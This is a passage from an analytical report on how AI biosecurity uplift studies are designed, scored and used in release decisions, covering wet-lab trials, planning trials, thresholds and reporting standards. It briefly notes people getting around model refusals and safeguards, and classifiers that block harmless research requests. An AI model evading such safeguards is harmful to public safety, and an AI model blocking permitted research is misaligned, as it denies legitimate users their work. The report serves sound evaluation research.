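The medical studies that Cook and colleagues reviewed had little response process evidence, and apparently none on examinees' thinking. The Active Site trial has much more, partly because it was easy to collect. A novice who misunderstands a step often types a question about it, which is logged, whereas a resident can misunderstand a simulated patient's symptoms without leaving any record of it. The team also had a reason to keep the logs, because it wanted to know how AI helps.

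The logs record only what people asked, not what they did with their hands. A disappointing result also prompted the closest look at the records, as often happens in medicine. If the AI group had done well on the DNA task, fewer people might have checked what "requested the right materials" meant.

### What predicted success

Medical researchers usually check scores against training level. Everyone in this trial was a novice, so the team compared success at growing cells with other characteristics. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of success (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). The relation was about equally strong in the internet group (1.95) and the AI group (1.84), so pooling the groups did not create it. Only 127 people took the reasoning test, which was given at the end of the study,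 so most of those who had dropped out are missing.

This shows that the task rewarded general ability, but not that it measured laboratory skill. Comparing the participants with trained scientists would test that better. Previous biology experience did not predict success, although the team had excluded anyone with much of it.

Heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success either (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues conclude that people who used AI more did no better, but the estimate is too imprecise to support this. People also chose how much to use AI. Someone who is stuck will ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

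The results also contain some evidence on internal structure, although the team did not present it that way. Models that allowed for each person's overall skill predicted the results much better than models that did not. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. Instead, four people in one group and five in the other completed all three core tasks, so the same few able participants tended to succeed repeatedly. This is reassuring about the tasks' consistency, but it also means the main outcome depended on how many able participants each group happened to get.

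### The choice of tasks and pass marks

An advisory board with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security helped design the trial, and the team piloted the tasks. The tasks left out important parts of the real work. The team simplified the DNA task, and participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy anything. They also did each task separately, so an early mistake could not spoil the materials for the next one.

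The team changed several pass marks after the trial began. On the second day, it added a lower standard for measuring liquids, because too few participants were reaching the original one and they all had to pass before going on. Before anyone submitted DNA, it reduced the amount required for partial credit from a level that the supplied kits could not easily produce. The most important change came after the sessions had ended, when the team cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure because it had given participants too little starting material to reach that figure. It based the new figure on what its own staff could achieve.

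The team made these changes before it knew which group each result belonged to, so it could not have chosen them to favour one group. Using staff performance as a benchmark is also a recognisable method, like using experienced surgeons to set a pass mark. But blinding doesn't show that a pass mark is set at the right level. A lower mark raises success rates in both groups, and these rates are now a baseline for what novices can do without AI. Nobody has shown that either the new mark or the old one corresponds to a dangerous level of skill.

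Active Site did arrange for outsiders to say in advance what the results would mean. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, at 30% and 40%.

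After learning the results, 65 of the 77 reconsidered the chance of a very large, human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most also thought that success on the trial's tasks would be closely associated with the ability to construct a more dangerous virus. Few uplift studies have collected informed opinions like these about what their outcome measure means. However, a changed forecast does not show that anyone's safety has changed, so it is only a first step towards consequences evidence.

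### The Los Alamos pilot and the case against hypothesis tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. None of them had done this kind of work before. The task took three days, and each person had two attempts. Five used only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

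On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it got through all three days. After two attempts, the totals were four and three. When the researchers tested the samples, they confirmed the protein for only three people with AI and two without it. One person in each group had therefore passed every stage without making a detectable product, which is a good reason to test the final product as well as the steps before it.

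With five people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other, such as five against one. The researchers describe their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are just as consistent with no uplift. Staff also offered help to anyone who was stuck, which may have made the groups' results more alike.

The researchers argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, a position they call "description over power". They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and watch how people use AI. They also argue that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, so it is more useful to learn how AI changes what people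 do.

Their own observations partly support this. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later text model seemed to avoid this, but its long answers slowed people down. Comparing success rates would have missed both problems. The first problem also suggests that having models refuse to give detailed instructions for certain equipment might work as a safeguard.

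Description can't replace a comparison, though. Differences between people are a reason to assign them at random and recruit enough of them for the differences to balance out. An observer who sees a novice succeed with AI doesn't know whether the novice would have succeeded without it. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, far more than the team had expected. Without that group, the 69% success rate with AI would have looked like a large uplift.

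In a METR post, one of the Active Site trial's authors recommends running a randomised trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests of AI models still predict what people can do. The Active Site result could surprise most experts because they had committed to a prediction about a specific number. The Los Alamos researchers also want large experiments that can be turned into quicker tests, so the two sides disagree more about how to analyse experiments than about which ones to run.

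Such trials are expensive, but not prohibitively so. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. The trial also took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

The Active Site trial supports part of each argument. Its formal test showed that a very large effect was unlikely, but most of what we know about why AI didn't help more comes from logs and notebooks. To address low completion rates, the Los Alamos researchers sensibly suggest letting everyone attempt every stage, even after failing the one before. Active Site allowed this only in part, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus.

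Their rule for sample size is less convincing. They suggest making the AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, which they think would be enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing even one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a single success would not show whether AI was responsible.

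### Anthropic's pilot and the UK's studies

Anthropic's laboratory pilot had eight participants. If they were split into two equal groups, the result would have been statistically significant only if everyone in one group succeeded and no one in the other did. Hong and colleagues class the pilot with the earlier laboratory studies that were small, short or both. A pilot of this size can help researchers find out whether a task is practical, but it can't show how much AI helps.

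The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied novices in laboratories. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no sample size or comparison group for this result, so it shows that novices can succeed with AI, but not that they needed it.

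The finding about heavier use seems to conflict with the Active Site trial, but both could be right. AISI may have used harder tasks or had participants who were better at asking questions. Or people who were already doing well may have reached more steps and so had more to ask about. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of AI use or training.

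AISI has also begun to connect written plans to laboratory results. In one of its studies, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. It then had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scores.

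Most written-plan studies lack this kind of evidence. To show that the scores separate good protocols from bad ones, researchers would also need to test some low-scoring protocols. Even if a protocol works in a laboratory, the novice who wrote it may not be able to carry it out.

### What a laboratory outcome leaves out

A laboratory result shows that a person produced something real under the conditions of the study. It doesn't necessarily show competence, especially when people can try as often as they like. In the Active Site trial, the median number of attempts needed to succeed at growing cells was three with AI and four without it. A hospital would not be satisfied with a resident who needed four tries to place a central line. But one success might be enough for someone planning an attack, so counting any success is reasonable for studying misuse, even though it is a poor measure of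 skill.

These studies also can't test several things that matter to a real attacker, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention, joining the stages together and persisting for months. Some of these omissions make the studies' tasks easier than a real attack. Others could make the studies underestimate AI's help, because AI might be useful for planning purchases or finding where a long process went wrong. METR notes that we don't yet know whether trials like these overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world. It adds that helping a novice is only one danger, and that studies of AI's help to expert teams will be much harder to run.

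### From mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and the strongest current models are much more capable. How far the results still apply depends on why participants failed. Better models should remove the problem of bad advice, but they may not help as much with poor manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle poorly worded questions better. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The calculation assumes that people who chose wrongly were as good at the bench as those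 who chose correctly, which is probably optimistic, but it also leaves out any help newer models might give with the bench work.

Experts disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on people lacking them. The internet group's success at growing cells supports this, since that task depends on careful technique that scientists usually learn from a mentor. But few people in either group could produce the virus, even though the team supplied the materials and the virus was easy to make.

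Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, and they may have overcorrected after guessing too high the first time.

Most recent tests of the newest models have no human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require AI to interpret raw laboratory data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. Such tests can show whether a model would still give the bad advice that models gave in 2025, but not whether a novice would follow good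 advice correctly. The 2025 results are therefore best used as a baseline for how novices perform without AI, and they are weak evidence that current models provide little uplift.

The profiles below cover only what each team published about its own laboratory work, so they leave out the forecasting survey and the reanalysis of the notebooks. The coding rules are the same as for the written-plan studies.

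| Source of evidence | Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Los Alamos pilot | AISI laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Procedure described only: advisers and piloting | Procedure described only: the team chose a harmless stand-in task and a technician tried it out | Not reported |
| Response process | Data reported: chat logs, searches, workload surveys and the internet group's use of AI | Data reported: observations of how people used AI and equipment | Not reported |
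| Internal structure | Data reported: the same people tended to succeed on different tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relations with other variables | Data reported: reasoning scores, earlier experience and amount of AI use, but no comparison with trained scientists | Data reported: completing the stages compared with making the protein | Data reported: heavier AI users succeeded more often |
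| Consequences | Procedure described only: pass marks, some of them changed before unblinding | Not reported | Not reported |

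## How uplift results are used in decisions to release AI models

AI companies that use uplift results to decide how to release a model can mistakenly release a dangerous model with too little protection or restrict a safe one. Consequences evidence would show how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

A company needs a comparison group and a threshold for dangerous uplift before it can use a score to decide whether to release a model. The comparison group is usually people who have only the internet. The company also needs safeguards to add when a model reaches the threshold, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests.

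Companies measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic's is what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Meta's includes existing AI models, according to a survey of company policies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. If each of ten successive models raised novices' scores by four points over the one before, the tenth would show a gain of 40 points over the tools of 2023 but only four points over existing AI.

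### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025, it required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic ran a trial to help decide whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 needed stronger safeguards, and described it in the models' system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other groups could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

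Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if people with the model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group. It considered a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated the ratios as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors.

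Both ratios were below 2.8, but Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them. It judged that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out dangerous uplift. In other tests, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on automated virology tasks. Anthropic later described the protections as a precaution.

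The caution was reasonable, because a trial this small can't distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. The system card reports a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points around each average without defining it. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Under those assumptions, requiring the whole interval to be below 2.8 would have led Anthropic to the same decision.

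No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have given only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, no model could have reached that either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

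A ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the control group had averaged 20%, the same Opus 4 group plans would have given a ratio of 3.15, above 2.8. If it had averaged 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1. A few unusually able or unmotivated people in the control group could make that much difference.

Anthropic said it based its thresholds on a threat analysis that the card does not set out. It acknowledged that written plans are much weaker evidence than real-world performance and that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in practice. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) started from the Opus 4 decision and asked whether such tests measure the danger at all.

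### Trials of newer models

Anthropic's later trials have mostly involved people with doctorates, because by default it now applies safeguards against helping novices. The table shows what the company counted as a notable result in each trial.

| Trial | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025): experts write a virology protocol | More than 2 times the control score, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | 1.97 times; 5.8 failures |
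| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026): biologists write a virology protocol | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview: biologists plan a catastrophic scenario | One plan that graders judge both highly uplifted and credible | No such plan |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026): teams plan a catastrophic biological scenario | None stated | Moderate to high uplift at most steps, by the teams' own account |
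| Claude Mythos 5: chemists plan a novel chemical attack | None stated | Moderate uplift |

Anthropic set the benchmark for Opus 4.5 before the trial, so it couldn't choose one to suit the result. The group with the model averaged 0.668, which implies a control score of about 0.34. The group would have needed about 0.68 to double the control score, so it fell short by about 0.01. Anthropic also relied on expert testing when it concluded that the model didn't need the next level of protection. It called the benchmark very conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and warned that it might change the benchmark later.

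Anthropic changed the benchmark for Mythos Preview by dropping the ratio and lowering the limit on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It said it did so because the protocol was already published. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, so they missed the new benchmark but would have met the old one. This assumes that Anthropic counted failures the same way in both cards. The counting may have differed slightly, since the figure for Opus 4.5 is 5.8 in one card and 5.6 in the other.

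The change probably had no effect on the safeguards, because Anthropic had decided to block help with known biological weapons anyway. But someone who read only the Mythos Preview card would not learn that the model had reached a level Anthropic had described five months earlier as an important signal.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write protocols by itself. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. The biologists seem to have added little on this task, so testing the model alone would have produced much the same result.

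All ten participants in the scenario trial for Mythos Preview had access to the model, and graders judged how much it had helped. Uplift in this design is the graders' opinion, not a measured difference between groups. Anthropic acknowledged in the same card that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement, because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In the chemical trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift but no scores. With groups this small, a standard rank test would give a statistically significant result only if the chemists with the model outscored those without it in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings.

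The evidence Anthropic considered strongest came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

That explanation is plausible. If the two kinds of team were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places about one time in five. But every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show whether specialists would have done better than non-specialists without it. Specialist knowledge may not have helped with the task.

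Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it, mainly because the model was weak at producing new ideas and at judging which plans would work. The company still used classifiers to restrict advanced biology research in a version it released as Claude Fable 5, and it planned to give vetted users fuller access. Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

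Other companies have relied less on human trials. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or four other developers, though it left out OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI activated its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that they were needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card describes a similar decision for the model's reasoning version. In the simulated laboratory test that Turner describes from the GPT-6.2 card, the model worked by itself.

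A company that adds safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed has less need for an uplift trial to justify them. It would still need a trial to justify removing them or to find out whether they are strong enough.

### Amazon's decision rule

Amazon's study (July 2026) was much larger than Anthropic's trials and had a more explicit rule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that 527 people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. One group had only the internet, and another had the internet and an unreleased Amazon model. A third group wrote plans without the model, then returned on a second day to revise them with it.

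At least two technical experts and two experts in security or terrorism scored each plan. They did not know who had used the model, and staff had removed remarks that would reveal this. The technical experts were also told not to penalise a plan for using bullet points if it covered the necessary steps. This should reduce the advantage of fluent writing, although Amazon did not test whether it did.

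The model counted as providing "material uplift" in a domain only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale. That means one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans.

Requiring so much makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. Suppose a model's true effect on one measure is exactly 10% of the scale for both kinds of plan. In each comparison, chance will push the observed gain below 10% about half the time. The model would therefore meet the size requirement on both only a quarter to a half of the time, depending on how closely the errors in the two comparisons are related. Testing many measures partly offsets this, because any one of them can trigger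 the rule.

In the comparison for revised plans, nobody revised a plan without the model, so the researchers can't separate the model's help from the effect of four more hours' work. Before-and-after tests of medical training have the same problem when they lack a comparison group.

Amazon's rule requires gains on both new and revised plans, and only the radiological domain met it. The paper describes the uplift there for new plans but doesn't discuss the gain for revised ones. In at least one domain, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans. A model that helped people write new plans but didn't improve existing ones would not count as dangerous under this rule, even though a novice attacker may well start without a plan.

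Amazon doesn't report a coefficient for agreement between raters. It called in another expert when two scores differed by at least three points on the 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a likelihood, but it doesn't say how often this happened. On average, the technical and operational experts disagreed widely. For biological plans written or revised with the model, the technical experts' average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%, and the operational experts' was 19.6%.

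That disagreement affected the result of a separate test of whether plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. Amazon used the lower of the two estimates, which was below its 4% threshold for mass casualties in the biological domain. The average, about 11%, would have exceeded it. Using the lower estimate protects against one group's exaggeration, but it also makes the result less likely to exceed the threshold.

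After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples of requests it should refuse and updated its content filter. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is closer to consequences evidence than anything in the other uplift studies, because Amazon acted on a result and then checked whether the changes had worked.

But the paper gives no scores or participant numbers for the follow-up. A smaller retest is easier to pass under a rule that requires statistical significance. And if the model passed because it refused requests, someone might still find a way around the refusals.

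### The thresholds compared with medical pass marks

Cook and colleagues gave no credit for pass marks that rested on group consensus without further detail. By that standard, Amazon documented only some of its thresholds. It chose two of them after discussions with experts and gave no basis for requiring a gain of 10%.

Amazon based its reliability thresholds on records of past plots. In the chemical domain, plotters had used a weapon in 214 of 387 known cases, so the threshold was 55%. In the radiological domain, they had done so in three of 42, so the threshold was 7%. The method is clear and others can check it, but the radiological rate is very imprecise because it is based on only three uses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 20%.

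Oddly, the method also sets lower thresholds for the types of attack at which past plotters failed more often. A plan with a 10% chance of success therefore exceeds the radiological threshold but falls far below the chemical one. Amazon applied these thresholds only to plans written with the model, so the result doesn't show how much of the danger came from AI.

A pass mark should also reflect how harmful each kind of error would be. In 2025, Anthropic asked whether it could rule out dangerous uplift, while Amazon asked whether it could demonstrate uplift. If a small study gave an unclear result, Anthropic's approach would lead to more safeguards and Amazon's would not. Anthropic's approach makes more sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a safe one.

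When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. To properly weigh the harm from too much restriction against the harm from too little, a company would need to know how many researchers its classifiers block and what work those researchers give up as a result.

Neither Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial nor Amazon's paper states what result the researchers expected. Without a prediction, readers cannot easily tell whether a surprising score reflects the model or a badly chosen threshold. If Anthropic had compared its upper threshold of 5 with a likely control score, it could have noticed in advance that no model would reach that threshold.

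A release threshold is harder to check against later outcomes than a pass mark. A hospital can compare complications among residents who narrowly passed and narrowly failed, but attacks are so rare that a release followed by none is little evidence that the threshold was right. Companies can more easily study how their safeguards perform after release, such as how often people get around them. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards and monitors misuse, but its June 2026 card doesn't use the findings to check its uplift thresholds.

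### What companies publish and withhold

Outsiders can judge these decisions only from what companies disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, drawn up with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

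Several criteria would fill gaps in the evidence on outcome measures. A company should describe who graded the answers and how closely the graders agreed. It should state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, why it chose those scores, and whether it did so before the test. It should also say what would prove its conclusion wrong, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation.

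STREAM is mainly for benchmarks. It includes preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, but says that meeting its criteria is not enough for such studies and that some criteria may need adapting. It covers only reporting quality, so a company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test. No item on its summary checklist covers what happened after an earlier decision, so even a perfect score would not reflect most consequences evidence.

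According to the paper on Amazon's study, STREAM found no model report that met all the criteria. STREAM uses Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as an example of a test that may be valuable but is less useful if outsiders can't examine the method. The card for that trial names the grading firm and the thresholds, but it doesn't say how many graders there were, how well they agreed or what the margins around the scores mean.

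Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. An attacker could learn which steps matter from a full rubric for a weapons plan, and what to fix from a list of critical failures. Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results secret but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. For nuclear risks, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models and gives the company only summary figures and guidance.

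For such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that companies give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. This would let someone check the evidence without helping attackers. The public would still have to trust that body's judgement, so it would help to know which questions it had examined.

But much of the missing information, such as an agreement coefficient, the number of people in a retest or the reason for choosing 10%, would not help anyone build a weapon. STREAM gives a reason to insist on such details with the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was withdrawn.

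Outside checking is hard because of the labor some tests require, as well as secrecy. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Another group with access to the model can rerun an automated test in a few days, but to repeat a trial with specialists, it would have to recruit and pay them, and would probably finish after the company had released the model.

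The profiles below group Anthropic's trials by type and use the same coding rules as before. Amazon is credited with consequences evidence because it reported historical data behind some thresholds and the outcome of a retest, though it gave no figures for the retest.

| Source of evidence | Anthropic: novices' plans (2025) | Anthropic: virology protocols (2025–2026) | Anthropic: scenarios, chemistry and crop exercise (2026) | Amazon (2026) |
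|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Procedure described only: a rubric covering key steps | Procedure described only: a rubric with 18 critical failures | Procedure described only: experts graded the work | Procedure described only: specialists helped define the stages and scenarios |
| Response process | Procedure described only: analysis of why the model failed | Not reported | Data reported: graders and participants described the model's errors | Data reported: how many plans involved technical instruction from the model |
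| Internal structure | Not reported | Not reported | Procedure described only: independent graders | Data reported: average ratings from two kinds of expert, but no agreement coefficient |
| Relations with other variables | Data reported: the model with more uplift also did better on automated tests | Data reported: people with the model compared with the model alone | Data reported: specialist and non-specialist teams compared | Not reported |
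| Consequences | Procedure described only: thresholds from an unpublished threat analysis | Procedure described only: benchmarks, later changed | Procedure described only: a benchmark for one of the trials | Data reported: past plots behind some thresholds, and a retest after mitigation |

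## A more complete set of evidence for an uplift study

Suppose a developer has trained a new AI model and must decide whether to release it with its usual safeguards or add a filter that blocks most questions about advanced laboratory work. The filter would make the model harder to misuse, but it would also hinder legitimate researchers. The developer runs an uplift study to help it choose. The study, its numbers and its costs are invented, but most of the methods already exist.

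Two hundred adults with no laboratory training take part. Half have only the internet, and half also have the model, with its refusals switched off. Over two days, each person writes plans for four laboratory projects. Most of the projects are harmless, and a few concern something dangerous. Two experts independently estimate the probability that each plan would work if a competent technician followed it. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average estimates, in percentage points. The developer will add the filter unless the study rules out an uplift of 10 points or more.

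Cook and Hatala mention that doctors learn not to order a test if the result won't change the patient's treatment. If the developer would add the filter whatever the study found, it should spend the money on testing the filter instead.

Before recruiting anyone, the team writes down the four inferences in Kane's approach and a result that would refute each. The costs are based on assumed rates of $150 an hour for experts and $600 a day for technicians, and they exclude about $220,000 for paying participants and grading the plans.

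| Inference | Assumption | Result that would refute it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Experts' estimates depend on what a plan proposes, not on how well it reads | Most of the uplift disappears when all the plans are in the same style | $60,000 |
| Generalisation | Other projects and experts would show a similar uplift | The model helps with a few projects and not with the rest | $45,000 |
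| Extrapolation | People who write better plans with AI could also do more harm | Plans with equal estimates work less often if the writer had AI | $140,000 |
| Decision | Using the result to decide about the filter does more good than harm | The filter blocks mostly harmless questions, and people easily get around it | $20,000 |

### Scoring

To hold style constant, the team takes 50 plans from each group and has a different AI model rewrite them all with the same headings, length and plain wording. New experts then estimate the rewritten plans' chances of success. Suppose the originals averaged 46% with AI and 35% without it, and the rewritten versions average 40% and 37%. The uplift falls from 11 points to three, so style accounted for most of the original uplift.

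The rewriting could also change the content, for example by adding a step that a vague plan left out. A specialist therefore lists the steps in both versions and discards any plan where the lists differ. The whole check costs about $19,000, mostly for the experts' time.

Experts might also reward the right terminology without noticing whether a plan makes sense. To test for this, the team copies 20 plans and inserts one fatal mistake into each copy, leaving the other wording unchanged. If experts give the faulty copies nearly the same estimates as the originals, their estimates don't depend enough on content.

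Five experts also think aloud while they grade six plans each, and two coders sort their reasons into content, style and guesses about who used AI. This costs about $6,000. If the experts often guess correctly, that would mean they were not really blind to the groups. The team should calculate the experts' agreement separately for each project and each group, because agreement can be good overall even when the experts can't judge one of the projects consistently.

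The coders then read the chat logs of 40 people from the AI group, which costs about $18,000. These people are chosen at random before anyone knows the results. The coders record whether each person asked for a complete plan, corrected the model or changed what it wrote. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* advises observers to document how people interact with AI and not to infer what they think or feel. This rule suits log coding because coders can agree more easily on whether someone pasted in an answer than on whether that person understood it. To learn about understanding, the team asks ten extra novices to think aloud as they work. These novices are not part of the trial because explaining every step might change how they write their plans.

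Such records can change how researchers interpret a result, as they did when Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the Active Site trial.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a framework for measuring "harmful capability uplift", or how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. It recommends a third condition in which the AI does the tasks alone. Here, the model writes five plans for each project and experts grade them, which costs about $15,000. If these plans score as well as the AI group's, the novices may have added little to the model's work, and their scores are weak evidence of their own ability.

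### Generalisation

Each person plans only four projects, but the study uses 20 in total, because AI may help much more with some projects than with others.

Suppose people's average estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 20 × √(2/100) = 2.8 points. Suppose also that the true uplift varies between projects with a standard deviation of 8 points. That adds an error of 8/√4 = 4 points if the study uses four projects, and 8/√20 = 1.8 points if it uses 20. Combining the two sources of error gives:

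four projects: √(2.8² + 4²) = 4.9

20 projects: √(2.8² + 1.8²) = 3.3

To rule out an uplift of 10 points with 95% confidence, the observed uplift must be at least 1.645 standard errors below 10. The observed uplift would have to be under 1.9 points with four projects, or under 4.5 points with 20. With only four projects, recruiting more people could not bring the standard error below 4 points. Using 20 projects adds no grading, because everyone still writes four plans. The extra cost is mainly for specialists to write and pilot the projects.

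The team should draw projects at random from a defined list so that it can't favour ones that are easy to write or grade. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* has researchers specify the stages a plan must cover, and Amazon's experts scored each stage separately. The team could list every combination of stage and type of work, then ask outside specialists what is missing. Reflection AI tested plans for only one biological threat and acknowledges that its result may not apply to others.

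Suppose the model adds 30 points on five of the projects and nothing on the other 15. The average uplift is 7.5 points, which matches none of the projects. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to tests of AI models and recommends narrowing a claim when the evidence supports only part of it. Its example is ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures, models did 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. ImageNet therefore supports claims about which model is better more strongly than claims about how often a model will be right. Likewise, the developer in the invented study could report the uplift for each type of work and filter only the topics where the model helped.

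### Extrapolation

Researchers cannot and must not check an attack plan by carrying it out, so they need other evidence to connect the experts' estimates to real danger.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which researchers can observe directly, from a construct, which they can't. Ideally, researchers measure the criterion or show that their test predicts it. If they can do neither, they have to reason through a construct, such as the ability to do complex laboratory work without help. They then need to show that scores on their test rise with other measures of that ability, and not with measures of something else, such as skill at writing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that showing this requires a "nomological network", a theory of how constructs relate to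 one another and to things people can observe. It concedes that building such a network is the main challenge.

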